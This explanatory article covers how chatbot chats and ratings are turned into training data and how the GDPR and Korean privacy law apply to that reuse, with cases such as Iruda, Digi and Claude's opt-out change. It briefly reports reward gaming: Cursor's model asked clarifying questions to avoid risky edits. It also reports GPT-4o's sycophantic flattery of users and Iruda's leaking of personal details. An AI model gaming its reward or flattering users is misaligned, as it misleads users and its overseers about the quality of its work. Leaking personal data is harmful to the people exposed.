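# Data protection law and the reuse of chatbot conversations and ratings as training data

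## How chats and ratings become training data, and the GDPR rules they meet

Companies that run chatbots keep users' messages and their ratings of the replies, and many train new models on both. The conversations provide examples of what users ask for, and the ratings indicate which answers they like. In the European Union, this reuse counts as processing personal data, so it falls under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU data protection law that has applied since 2018. The GDPR limits what a company may use the chats for, requires a legal basis for each use, restricts transfers abroad and gives people a right to have data about them deleted.

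EU legislators adopted the GDPR in 2016, more than six years before ChatGPT came out, so it contains no rule written for chatbots. Regulators have had to apply general rules to a new practice, one company at a time. In an early case in 2021, South Korea's regulator fined a chatbot maker under Korean law. Decisions were still coming out in November and December 2026. Many of the disputes depend on engineering details: who reads a chat, which model is trained on it, and what remains afterwards.

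### One chat, from keyboard to log

Anna, an invented user, lives in Ghent. She tells a free chatbot that her finger joints have ached for six weeks and that she has a rash on her cheeks. She adds that her sister, Marie Claes, was diagnosed with lupus at 31, and asks whether she could have it too. The chatbot shows two replies side by side and asks which she prefers. Reply A lists the blood tests a doctor would probably order and urges her to book an appointment this week. Reply B is warmer and shorter, and attributes the aches to stress. Anna picks Reply A.

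The company's log now holds her message, both replies, her choice, her account identifier and the time. It probably also holds details such as which version of the model wrote each reply and whether she carried on chatting. Engineers most want the preference data, meaning records of which model replies people preferred, whether people stated the preference in a rating or the company inferred it from their behaviour.

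### From the log to the training set

Companies publish little about how they turn chats and ratings into training data. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), a detailed recent exception, describes how Meta built 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The last eight versions learned from the conversations of real users as well as those of internal testers.

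Millions of chats are too many to train on, so Meta selects a subset. Automatic checks first look for "high-risk identifiers" and unsafe content, with the aim of keeping anything that identifies a person out of the later stages. Software then converts each chat into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and drops chats whose embeddings are too close to one another. Meta also applies quotas to the remaining samples. For instance, at least 10% must be first turns of a conversation, and no single character may supply more than 3%.

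This kind of filter would probably catch the name "Marie Claes" in Anna's message. It would be less likely to catch the detail about a sister diagnosed with lupus at 31. A company also has a reason to keep that detail, since a medical question without the medical history is poor training material.

Then people read some of the chats. Meta's annotators see the conversation so far and the latest reply or replies. They answer questions about quality, rank pairs of replies, or rewrite bad ones. OpenAI also has human reviewers. Nie and colleagues also tested how many readers a chat needs. They had three annotators judge each pair, then trained one model only on the pairs where all three agreed and another on a single label picked at random. On a test set of unanimous judgements, the models reached 70.9% and 71.0% accuracy. One reader per chat therefore did about as well as three for training,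 though the team still needed unanimous labels to measure progress. Using fewer readers lowers costs and also matters under the GDPR, which allows a company to use only as much personal data as its purpose needs.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Anna's choice is one bit of information about one pair of replies. To get something more general out of many such choices, engineers train a reward model: a model that takes a conversation and a reply and returns a score. The usual method goes back to a 1952 paper by Bradley and Terry on paired comparisons. It treats the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B as the logistic function of the difference between the scores:

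$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.4. The formula converts the difference of 0.8 into a probability of 0.69 that Anna picks A. She did pick A, so the loss, which training tries to reduce, is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. Training then adjusts the model's weights to widen the gap a little. Had she picked B, the loss would have been 1.17, and training would have pushed the scores in the other direction, more than twice as strongly. Only the difference between the scores matters, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same result.

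In reinforcement learning, the reward model stands in for Anna and users like her. The chatbot writes replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring replies become more likely. At Meta, many of the prompts come from recent user chats. Nie and colleagues found that using prompts from the latest model's traffic raised their measure of how much active users engage by 10.6% relative to using prompts from older versions' traffic. That result gives a company an ongoing reason to keep collecting chats.

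Meta also uses a simpler technique called rejection sampling. A model generates several replies to each user prompt, and the reward model scores them. If the highest score is above a threshold, the prompt and that reply become an example for the chatbot to imitate. Anna's message could enter the training text this way even if she had never rated anything.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and goes straight from preferences to a changed chatbot, by way of some algebra. Suppose a company wants a chatbot that earns high scores while staying close to the model it started from, and a number β sets how close. The best such chatbot gives each reply the starting model's probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solve this for the score r, and the score equals β times the logarithm of how much more probable the reply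 has become, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Replies A and B answer the same prompt, so that term cancels when one subtracts their scores. What is left goes into the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$\text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_0(A)} - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_0(B)}\right)$$

Here π is the probability of a reply under the chatbot in training, and π₀ is its probability under the starting model. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has made reply A about 20 times as probable as before (a logarithm of 3) and reply B about 150 times less probable (a logarithm of −5). The logarithms differ by 8, and multiplying by β gives 0.8. This corresponds to a probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37, as in the reward-model example.

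DPO trains the chatbot directly on Anna's message and the two replies, without a scoring model. Meta's team relied mostly on reinforcement learning and used DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style.

### Ratings people give and ratings companies infer

Anna stated her preference, but most users never do, so companies also infer preferences from behaviour, such as asking for another answer, editing the output, copying it, or giving up and closing the window. *WildReward* (2026) treats the user's next message as the rating. Under its labelling instructions, "Okay, next question" counts as neutral by default, while "Interesting, then what happens if we scale it?" counts as positive engagement.

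Such inferences are unreliable. According to *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026), whether a user copies a reply depends both on whether they liked it and on whether they tend to take such actions at all. A user's silence therefore doesn't show whether they were satisfied or annoyed.

Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with artificial friends and fictional characters, published an early large test of both kinds of signal in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The models are tiny by today's standards, but the paper shows clearly how the data are used. The researchers collected 50 million partial conversations, each ending in a chatbot reply. They labelled replies by whether the user kept talking, whether the user pressed the retry button, and how many stars the user gave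 when asked. The app asked for a rating on about 5% of replies. A reward model trained on these labels then chose the best of four candidate replies each time the chatbot spoke, while the chatbot's own weights did not change.

To see whether this worked, the team ran A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen groups of users. One thirty-day test had a separate group of new users for each reward model and another group with none. The figures are changes relative to the group with no reward model.

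| What the reward model predicted | Average conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not retry | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The margins of error in the last column are about 4.5 points either way. Star ratings did worse, as a reward model that predicted four-star ratings lengthened conversations by 1.2%, well inside the margin of error. Some 84% of ratings were already four stars, the maximum. Irvine and colleagues also found that ten times as much training data for the reward model added about 11 points to the gain in conversation length, while a reward model ten times as large added 5. That gives companies a reason to spend on keeping more chats rather than on a larger reward model. All of these numbers measure how long people talked and whether they came back, so the tests could not show whether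 users were better off.

The best-known example of stated ratings going wrong comes from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its longer account of 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several weighted reward signals at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked good alone, together weakened the main signal that had been holding sycophancy in check.

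The small group of users who tested the update liked it, as might be expected of a model that flatters its users, and OpenAI released it although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Because several things changed at once, this account does not show how much of the damage was due to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It does establish that ratings from ChatGPT users went into training a model that other people then used.

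Meta's engineers trained models to predict thumbs-up reactions and whether a user would continue within ten minutes. They found behavioural data too noisy to serve as the main reward, and in the end used the two predictions only to select training examples. Even with annotators' preferences as the main reward, training went too far in their twelfth version. The reward model scored its replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user chats, an unusually high figure, but engagement among active users fell by 2.9% in the live test.

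Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, has the shortest loop of all. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes turning users' reactions into reward signals and releasing a new version of the model as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.1%. The model also learned to exploit the reward by asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, since it was not penalized for code it had not written. If Anna's chatbot were updated on that schedule, her chat could already have been used to train a released model by the time she changed her mind at breakfast.

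### Why all of it is personal data

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) applies to personal data, meaning "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Anna's message qualifies because it describes her body and is linked to her account. Because it concerns health, it is also special category data, as is data about sex life, religion and political opinions. Article 9 forbids the use of such data unless an exception applies.

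Anna's rating is personal data too, because it records her judgement, at a known time, of advice on her own symptoms. A user's ratings can be revealing when taken together. *Companionship without privacy*, an early commentary on companion chatbots, gives the example of a user who consistently rewards explicit or extremist replies. Inferred ratings are also personal data. A database note that account 48213 abandoned a chat about lupus relates to a person just as a thumbs-down does.

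Marie's details are her personal data. She never used the chatbot or accepted its terms, and she has no settings page where she could refuse. Anna breaks no rule by mentioning her, because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activity, but the exemption does not cover the company that stores the message. *Data Protection and Large Language Models*, a chapter of EU training material, points out that a model's output about an identifiable person may also be personal data, even when it is false.

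If the company deletes the account number from the record, but it or someone else can still link the record to Anna with additional information, the record is pseudonymised data and the GDPR applies in full. Only anonymous data, which nobody can reasonably link to a person, fall outside the law. Free text is hard to anonymise because people mention their street, their employer and their sister's illness. Whether a trained model still contains personal data depends partly on memorisation, which means that the model retains training text in a form that someone can extract.

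### The rules that apply

The GDPR (European Union, 2016) applies to companies outside the EU that offer goods or services to people inside it, whether or not they charge. It therefore covers a free chatbot that a California company offers to people in the EU.

Article 5 sets out the GDPR's principles. *Principles of Data Protection*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, treats complying with them as the first step to complying with the rest of the law. A company must process data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Under the principle of purpose limitation, it must collect data for a stated purpose and may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Article 6(4) gives a test for compatibility. The company may collect no more data than it needs, must keep them accurate and secure, may not store them longer than necessary, and must be able to show that it complies with all these principles.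 Anna wrote to learn about her joints. Training next year's model is a different purpose, which the company has to justify separately.

Every use also needs at least one of the six legal bases in Article 6:

- consent, a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement by a clear act;
- necessity for a contract with the person;
- a legal obligation;
- protection of someone's vital interests;
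- a task in the public interest;
- legitimate interest, where the processing is necessary for an interest of the company or a third party and the person's own interests or rights do not outweigh it.

*Companionship without privacy* considers only consent, contract and legitimate interest as possible legal bases for companion chatbots. Contract looks weak for training because the EU's Court of Justice requires the processing to be "objectively indispensable" to the contract's purpose, and the chatbot can answer Anna without any later model learning from her. That leaves consent or legitimate interest. The commentary grants that a rating button is less opaque than covert tracking, but doubts that legitimate interest covers the reuse of ratings when users do not know about it, cannot opt out, and have their whole unfiltered chat history included. For health data, a company needs an Article 9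 exception as well as a legal basis. The obvious exception is explicit consent, an express statement of agreement, which Anna could give for herself but hardly for Marie.

Anna has a right of access, so she can demand a copy of the data the company holds about her. She can also object to processing based on legitimate interest, and the company must then stop unless it shows compelling grounds to continue. She can ask for erasure, which the company must grant in certain situations, such as when she withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains. Marie has the same rights, but to use them she would first have to find out that the chat exists.

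These duties fall mainly on the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions, as a labelling contractor might. *Data Protection and Large Language Models* regards the model's provider as the likely controller during training. But if a hospital buys a chatbot service, the hospital will usually be the controller for its patients' chats and the provider its processor. If the provider then trains its own models on those chats, it is deciding on a purpose of its own and becomes a controller for that use.

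National supervisory authorities enforce these rules. For a company with offices in several EU countries, the authority where it has its main establishment takes the lead, and the authorities agree on common guidance in the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). An authority can order a company to stop processing data or to delete it. It can also fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the principles, the legal bases, people's rights or the transfer rules. For breaches of most of the organisational duties of controllers and processors, the maximum is €10 million or 2%, again whichever is higher.

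Some of these rules may change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states agreed a negotiating position on a reform package, the Digital Omnibus. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the package would explicitly allow companies, under the GDPR, to rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI models. Many companies already do this, though its legality is disputed. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states would keep the current definition of personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, and the current GDPR governs Anna's chat until the two sides agree on a text.

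## Purpose limitation: the Iruda chatbot and conversations collected for another app

Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, ran two relationship-advice apps, Text At and Science of Love. Users submitted conversations from KakaoTalk, a popular Korean messaging app, and got back an analysis. Scatter Lab collected billions of private messages this way and used them to make a different product, a chatbot called Iruda that played a 20-year-old student. Iruda launched on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020.

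More than 750,000 people used Iruda in under a month, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The First Case Where the Personal Information Protection Act was Applied*. Some complained that it made racist, homophobic and ableist remarks. The chatbot also gave out app users' names, addresses and bank account numbers, as Kim reported in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* (2021). Scatter Lab closed it about three weeks after launch. The company maintained that it had complied with privacy law, according to MLex's *South Korean AI developer shuts down chatbot following privacy violation probe*. On 12 January 2021 the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), the national regulator, opened an investigation.

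The leaks followed from the way Iruda worked, which Jo describes in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*. Scatter Lab trained the model on about 9.4 billion sentences from some 600,000 users, without deleting or encrypting the names, phone numbers and addresses in them. It also put about 100 million sentences by women in their twenties into a database of replies. Iruda answered by picking a sentence from this database, rather than composing one word by word as ChatGPT does. When it gave a stranger an address, a woman had probably once typed that address to somebody she knew. Each conversation also included another person, who may never have used either app.

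### The words "new service development"

On 28 April 2021 the regulator found eight breaches of Korea's Personal Information Protection Act and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won (about $92,900), or roughly 15 US cents for each user whose messages were used to train the model.

Several of the breaches had little to do with AI. Scatter Lab had collected data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent, processed information about people's sex lives without asking for separate consent, and kept the data of users who had left. It had also posted AI models on the code-sharing site GitHub with 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences, which included 22 first names and 34 place names.

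The regulator held that Scatter Lab had used the messages beyond the purpose for which it collected them. The privacy policies of both apps listed "new service development" among the uses of the data, and Scatter Lab treated logging in as agreement, but the regulator held that nobody could foresee Iruda from those three words. *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021) adds that the regulator doubted that users had agreed to a new service that could show their conversations to other people.

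The regulator's chairman acknowledged that experts disagreed during the proceedings. Park, a lawyer at a Korean firm, explains that a developer often cannot describe a future service when it collects the data, and going back to every user later is hard, so it writes a vague clause. Removing the identifying details from free text instead is also hard. The vague clause still gives users little idea of what they are agreeing to.

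A month later, PIPC published its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Personal Information Protection Self-Checklist* (2021), which shows what it would have accepted. The regulator asks companies to name the data (such as dialogue from a particular messaging service), the purpose (such as developing the chatbot algorithm of a named service) and the number of months they will keep the data. As an example of invalid consent, it describes a company that links to a privacy policy with a sweeping purpose and treats the user as having agreed.

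About 300 users were also joining a collective suit against Scatter Lab by late January 2021, according to Kang's *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins*. On 12 June 2025 the Seoul Eastern District Court awarded the plaintiffs up to 400,000 won each, over 2,000 times what the regulator's penalty came to per user. Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab* reports that the court rejected the company's defences that it had pseudonymised the data well enough and that training a chatbot was "scientific research". Scatter Lab appealed the decision.

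Korean law has since become more favourable to AI developers. On 20 August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment that lets companies use lawfully collected personal data to develop AI, even if they collected it for another purpose (PIPC, *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly*, 2026). The new rule applies where pseudonymised or anonymous data would be inadequate, or where AI development in the public interest needs the data. The regulator must review each use, and companies must disclose it. The amendment takes effect six months after promulgation. It might not have permitted Iruda's use of personal data, because Scatter Lab had not collected all of that data lawfully.

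### The same facts under the GDPR

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) divided the purpose limitation principle in Article 5(1)(b) GDPR into two requirements in *Digi Távközlési és Szolgáltató Kft. v Nemzeti Adatvédelmi és Információszabadság Hatóság* (2022).

The first requirement is that the company collects the data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes". It must identify its purpose by the time it collects the data and state it clearly. Scatter Lab's phrase "new service development" would very likely fail this requirement. It is no more precise than "improving users' experience" and "future research", which the Article 29 Working Party, the forerunner of the EDPB, gave in 2013 as examples of purposes that are usually too vague without more detail.

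The second requirement, compatibility, applies when a company wants to use the data for a new purpose. The company can do so if the person consents or a suitable law allows it. Otherwise, Article 6(4) requires it to consider at least five factors: the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the nature of the data, the possible consequences for people, and the safeguards.

Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, had a server failure in April 2018 and copied the data of about a third of its private customers into a test database. It fixed the fault but left the copy in place for nearly 18 months. Then an "ethical hacker" told the company that they had accessed data on around 322,000 people. The Hungarian authority fined Digi 100 million forint, about €248,000.

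The CJEU held that everything a company does with data after collecting them is "further processing", including copying them into a new database. So a chatbot company is already processing Anna's chat further when it moves the chat from its log to a training set, before any model is trained on it. The court also explained that the five factors test whether there is a specific, logical and sufficiently close link between the old purpose and the new use, and whether customers could legitimately expect that use. Correcting errors could pass this test, subject to the Hungarian court's findings, because the errors threatened the service for which Digi had collected the data. But Digi broke the separate rule against storing data longer than necessary by keeping the copy after it had corrected the errors.

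Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* suggests that meeting one of the factors may be enough to make a new use of data compatible with the original purpose. That is hard to reconcile with Article 6(4), which requires the controller to consider all five. The difference would not affect the Iruda case, because every factor counts against Scatter Lab. Users had submitted private messages between romantic partners to get advice, and the company used them, without removing the names, in a chatbot meant to entertain strangers. Some of those strangers then received other people's addresses.

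The research defence might look more promising in Europe, because Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR treats further processing for scientific research as compatible with the original purpose if the company applies suitable safeguards. But Iruda's database of replies was part of a running service, and the Korean regulator's checklist sensibly distinguishes operating a service, which is generally not research, from developing AI technology, which may be.

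### Anna's chat, reused twice

Anna's question about her joints is a closer case. Suppose her chatbot sometimes cuts its answer short when a message mentions two patients. Engineers copy a few hundred affected chats, including hers, find and fix the error, and delete the copies. Now suppose instead that the company uses her chat to train a new companion app, in which an artificial friend talks to strangers.

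| Factor | Fixing the chatbot's fault | Training the companion app |
|---|---|---|
| Link between purposes | Close. Anna wanted an answer, and the fault spoils answers. | Thin. She asked about symptoms, and the app provides company. |
| Context | People expect a provider to repair the service they are using. | Anna confided in one service and may never have heard of the other. |
| Nature of the data | Health data on Anna and her sister Marie, which calls for great caution. | The same health data. |
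| Consequences | A few engineers may read the chat. | The app might repeat a detail to a stranger, and the company may struggle to remove it from the model. |
| Safeguards | Few copies, restricted access and prompt deletion. | The company can filter out names, but a sister's lupus diagnosis at 31 may get through. |

The repair probably passes the compatibility test, provided the engineers delete the copies. The companion app probably fails it, and better filtering would help with only two of the five factors. Even the repair needs an Article 9 exception for the health data.

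According to recital 50 of the GDPR, a compatible use needs no legal basis separate from the one that allowed the collection. If Anna's provider collected her message under its contract with her, it could argue that the contract also covers a compatible later use. But recitals only help to interpret the binding articles, and lawyers dispute how far companies can rely on this one.

### Why "improving the service" is a contested purpose

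Providers most want to train the next version of the same chatbot, a use that lies between the two examples and that they usually call improving the service. In its 2021 checklist, the Korean regulator, PIPC, says a company needs no further consent for this unless there are special circumstances, because improving a service is reasonably related to providing it, users can predict it, and it is unlikely to harm them unfairly. Under PIPC's August 2025 guidelines on generative AI, a company can also keep its existing legal basis while it stays within the original purpose, according to a summary by the law firm Shin & Kim.

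This works well enough for a spelling correction but less well for chatbots, partly because "improve" can mean almost anything. Repairing cut-off answers is an improvement, but the company also sees making people talk for longer as one. Chai Research's reward models lengthened conversations without any evidence that users were better off. Anna might expect the company to repair cut-off answers but object to it making people talk for longer.

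It is also hard to say where one service ends and another begins. A company can put the same underlying model into a chatbot, a coding tool and a product for hospitals, and can use a reward model trained partly on Anna's choice of reply to score answers in all three. If Scatter Lab had added Iruda to the Science of Love app, it could have called the chatbot an improvement to an existing service, even though the women whose sentences Iruda repeated would have been just as exposed.

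Funta and Kohlenz (2026), in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, question whether "machine learning" can be a purpose. It is a method, which a company could use for purposes as different as detecting fraud and writing love letters. They suggest treating training, validation and use of a model as legally distinct stages, each of which may involve a change of purpose. Their examples come from sales, but the approach suits chat data well. A provider would have to explain why it may train on a user's message and, separately, what it may do with the resulting model.

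A provider can avoid the compatibility test by naming model training as a purpose from the start. The CJEU held in *Digi* that the test applies only when the new purpose differs from the original one. Several chatbot companies have rewritten their terms to do this. For chats collected after such a change, the questions become whether the stated purpose is specific enough and which legal basis supports it.

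### Contract as a legal basis, and the fine on WhatsApp

Contract is the most convenient legal basis for a provider because it requires no separate consent and the right to object does not apply to it. In its 2019 guidelines, the EDPB took the view that contract generally does not cover improving a service or developing new features. People sign up for a service as it exists. A company may write future improvements into its terms, but it can usually deliver what it promised without analysing how each customer behaves.

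Shortly before the GDPR began to apply in May 2018, WhatsApp told users to accept new terms if they wanted to keep using the app. It argued that their acceptance formed a contract, and that performing it required processing their data for service improvement and security. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the lead authority for WhatsApp, at first agreed because it regarded continual improvement as part of the agreement. Authorities in other countries objected, and in December 2022 the European Data Protection Board overruled the Irish draft decision. In January 2023 the Irish regulator announced a fine of €5.5 million and gave WhatsApp six months to comply.

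The decision does not settle the matter for chatbots. WhatsApp can carry messages between people without learning from what they write, but providers argue that nobody can maintain a chatbot without learning from its use. People ask about new events and find new ways around safety rules, and some faults appear only after release. At Meta, Nie and colleagues got better results from prompts taken from the latest model's traffic than from older ones. If the providers are right, a company that stopped learning from its chatbot's use would give Anna a steadily worse product.

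The argument is strong for monitoring and repair but weaker for training on everyone's chats. OpenAI dealt with its sycophantic update of April 2025 by withdrawing it, which did not require training on the conversations the update had spoiled. A provider can also learn from paid testers and users who volunteer, though they may differ from the general public.

The opt-out settings that some providers offer further weaken the contract argument. If the chatbot answers Anna equally well after she switches training off, then training on her chat cannot be indispensable to her contract. The legal test concerns what the contract with Anna requires. A provider may need chats from enough people without needing Anna's in particular, but that need fits better under legitimate interest, where a regulator can weigh it against the risks to Anna and Marie.

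## Consent and opt-out: the training settings of ChatGPT, Claude and other chatbots

Contract is a weak legal basis for training on chats, so most providers have to rely on consent or legitimate interest. Users can rarely tell which, because either can appear as a switch in the settings menu. Anthropic's change from opt-in to opt-out for Claude in 2025 shows how much the difference matters.

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), dated 28 August, extended training to chats and Claude Code programming sessions on Free, Pro and Max accounts if users allowed it. The change did not apply to Claude for Work, Claude for Government, Claude for Education or the API, the interface through which other companies build Claude into their products. Previously, chats generally stayed out of training unless the user opted in. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*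 made exceptions only for chats that users reported to the company, for example by rating a reply, and for chats that its safety systems flagged.

### The notice to Claude users

Existing users saw a pop-up about the new terms. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* describes a large black "Accept" button, a faint "Not now" and a small training switch that was already on. Anthropic first gave these users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. After that, they had to choose in order to keep using Claude. New users chose when they signed up.

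The new terms covered only new or resumed chats. If Anna had asked Claude about her joints in July 2025 and never returned to that chat, Anthropic would not have used it for training. If she had resumed the chat in November to discuss her blood test results, and her training setting was on, Anthropic could have used the whole conversation.

Allowing training also extended storage from 30 days to five years. The 30 days start only when the user deletes a chat, which otherwise stays in her history. Anthropic then removes it from its storage systems within that time, according to its page *How long do you store my data?* The five years apply to a de-identified copy in the training pipeline. According to heise online's *Opt-out required*, Anthropic justified the longer period by saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that consistent data over longer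 periods makes models more predictable. Five years is at least two and a half times as long as that development period.

### Why a switch that starts on is not consent

Under Article 4(11) GDPR, consent requires a clear act. Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person agreed, and it must keep the request distinct from other matters and put it in plain language. People can withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing must be as easy as giving it. Consent may not be freely given if a company makes a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need.

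The EU's Court of Justice applied the requirement of a clear act in its 2019 *Planet49* judgment. A German company ran an online lottery whose entry page had a pre-ticked box agreeing to advertising cookies, which entrants could untick. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not valid consent, because nobody can tell whether a person who does so agreed to the cookies or never read the text. Pressing the button to enter the lottery did not count as agreement to the cookies either.

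Claude's pop-up looks a lot like that page. The training switch was already on, and the button beside it accepted new terms. The Decoder concluded that this design could not produce valid consent, which is very probably right. But EU law requires consent for advertising cookies, whereas a company may try to justify training under legitimate interest.

Anthropic appears to have adopted an opt-out model for training on Claude conversations. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, found that the revised terms cited a "legitimate interest" in making sure AI has a positive impact on society. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents, quotes a later clause that lets Anthropic train on chats "unless you opt out". Anthropic's announcement, by contrast, described users as choosing to allow training, so a user could reasonably think the company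 had asked for her consent.

Google relies on both legal bases in Gemini. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* cites legitimate interest for using chats to improve its models, and consent for using audio and the video and screens people share in spoken conversations. The setting for audio and video is off by default, as consent requires. The *Privacy Policy* of the French company Mistral AI gives legitimate interest as the basis for training and describes the training setting as a way to object, with a separate entry for withdrawing consent.

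### The right to object

Under Article 21 GDPR, a person can object to processing based on legitimate interest only "on grounds relating to his or her particular situation". The company can refuse on compelling grounds or if it needs the data for legal claims. Opting out through a chatbot's training settings is easier because the user doesn't have to give a reason.

Until a user opts out, the company may train on her chats, provided that legitimate interest is a valid legal basis for doing so. If the company relied on consent instead, it would need her agreement first.

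The complaint about the pop-up's design still applies when a company relies on legitimate interest. The company must tell people about their right to object clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them. A small switch in a box whose main button accepts new terms is hard to reconcile with that requirement.

Users who turn training off can also lose features. Gemini's Keep activity setting controls both training and the saving of chats. If users switch it off, new chats no longer appear in their history, and Gemini loses access to some connected apps, including Google Workspace. Google still keeps the chats for 72 hours to run the service. ChatGPT lets users refuse training and keep their history, which suggests that a provider can separate the two. If Google relied on consent here, the lost features would cast doubt on whether users had agreed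 freely. Under legitimate interest, the lost features still discourage users from exercising their legal right to object.

### What the companies' policies disclose

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) compared the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*. They collected 28 documents by following the links from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and by opening a new account with each chatbot to find the documents a user would see. They coded the documents by hand, using categories drawn mainly from California's privacy law and partly from the GDPR, and a second team member reviewed each person's coding.

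The researchers concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, after taking Anthropic's August announcement into account. The evidence on Amazon was thin. Its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in its Nova chatbot. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing details such as names and phone numbers from chats before training. Users would have had trouble piecing this together. OpenAI, for example, spread its rules over at least six documents.

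The study covers what companies disclosed, so it cannot show what they did with the data. It is also inconsistent in places. For instance, the text reports no clear way to opt out at Google, but the summary table lists one. The researchers recommend that lawmakers require opt-in.

The providers' pages from autumn 2026 confirm the main finding for ChatGPT, and Mistral's chatbot Vibe, formerly Le Chat, works the same way. The table describes personal accounts in late 2026, except where it gives an earlier date.

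| Chatbot | Training on chats by default | Earlier chats, once the user switches training off | What a rating releases while training is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | OpenAI promises only to leave out new conversations | The whole conversation |
| Claude | Yes, unless the user opts out | Left out of future training runs | The whole conversation |
| Gemini | Yes for adults (March 2025) | Google promises only to leave out future chats; the user can delete earlier ones | The last 24 hours of chats |
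| Vibe | Yes on the free plan | Mistral stops training on the user's data | The input and output, if the user adds a comment |
| Meta AI (May 2025) | Yes | No clear way to opt out | Not stated |

The Meta entry comes from King and colleagues, who studied American policies. In the EU, Meta has offered an objection form. Mistral contradicts itself about its paid Pro plan. Its *Can I opt out of my input or output data being used* tells Pro users to opt out if they don't want their documents used, while its *Privacy* states that Pro conversations are not used by default.

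A ChatGPT user may need to change more than one setting to opt out completely. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* lists separate controls for voice recordings and for the working environments of Codex, its programming tool. In the Daybreak programme, which gives approved users access for sensitive security work, OpenAI may train on sessions even when the main setting is off. Anthropic likewise keeps the right to improve the models that detect harmful content using chats that its safety systems flag.

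OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral all leave their main business accounts out of training by default. Users of ChatGPT Pro and Claude Max have to opt out, although these are paid plans too. The distinction is therefore closer to one between organisations and individuals than to the two-tier system King and colleagues describe, in which paying customers get privacy automatically. It makes legal sense, since training on a business customer's chats would make the provider a controller. Organisations can also negotiate, which individual users cannot.

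### When a thumbs-up overrides the setting

Suppose Anna has switched training off. She asks about her joints and her sister Marie's lupus, then asks for a soup recipe in the same chat and gives the recipe a thumbs up. On ChatGPT or Claude, the company may now train on the whole conversation. On Gemini, Google could collect the lupus question with her feedback even if she had asked it in a different chat that morning, because it collects the last 24 hours of chats as context, including uploaded files and data from connected apps.

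Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* explains that the company separates rated conversations from the user's identity before using them, and keeps them for up to five years. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related chats for up to three years.

A rating is a clear act, but it expresses an opinion of the soup recipe. It would be consent to training only if Anna knew at that moment what she was releasing and specifically agreed to release it. A sentence in a help page she has never opened would not be enough, though a plain notice beside the button might be.

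Mistral AI's *Do you use my user data to train your Artificial Intelligence models?* describes a rating with a comment as authorising the use of data for training, which sounds like consent. Yet the company's privacy policy gives legitimate interest as the legal basis for using feedback. If that is the basis, Anna has already objected to the use of her medical history, and it is hard to see why praising a recipe should cancel that objection. Mistral advises users who do not want this use to give no feedback.

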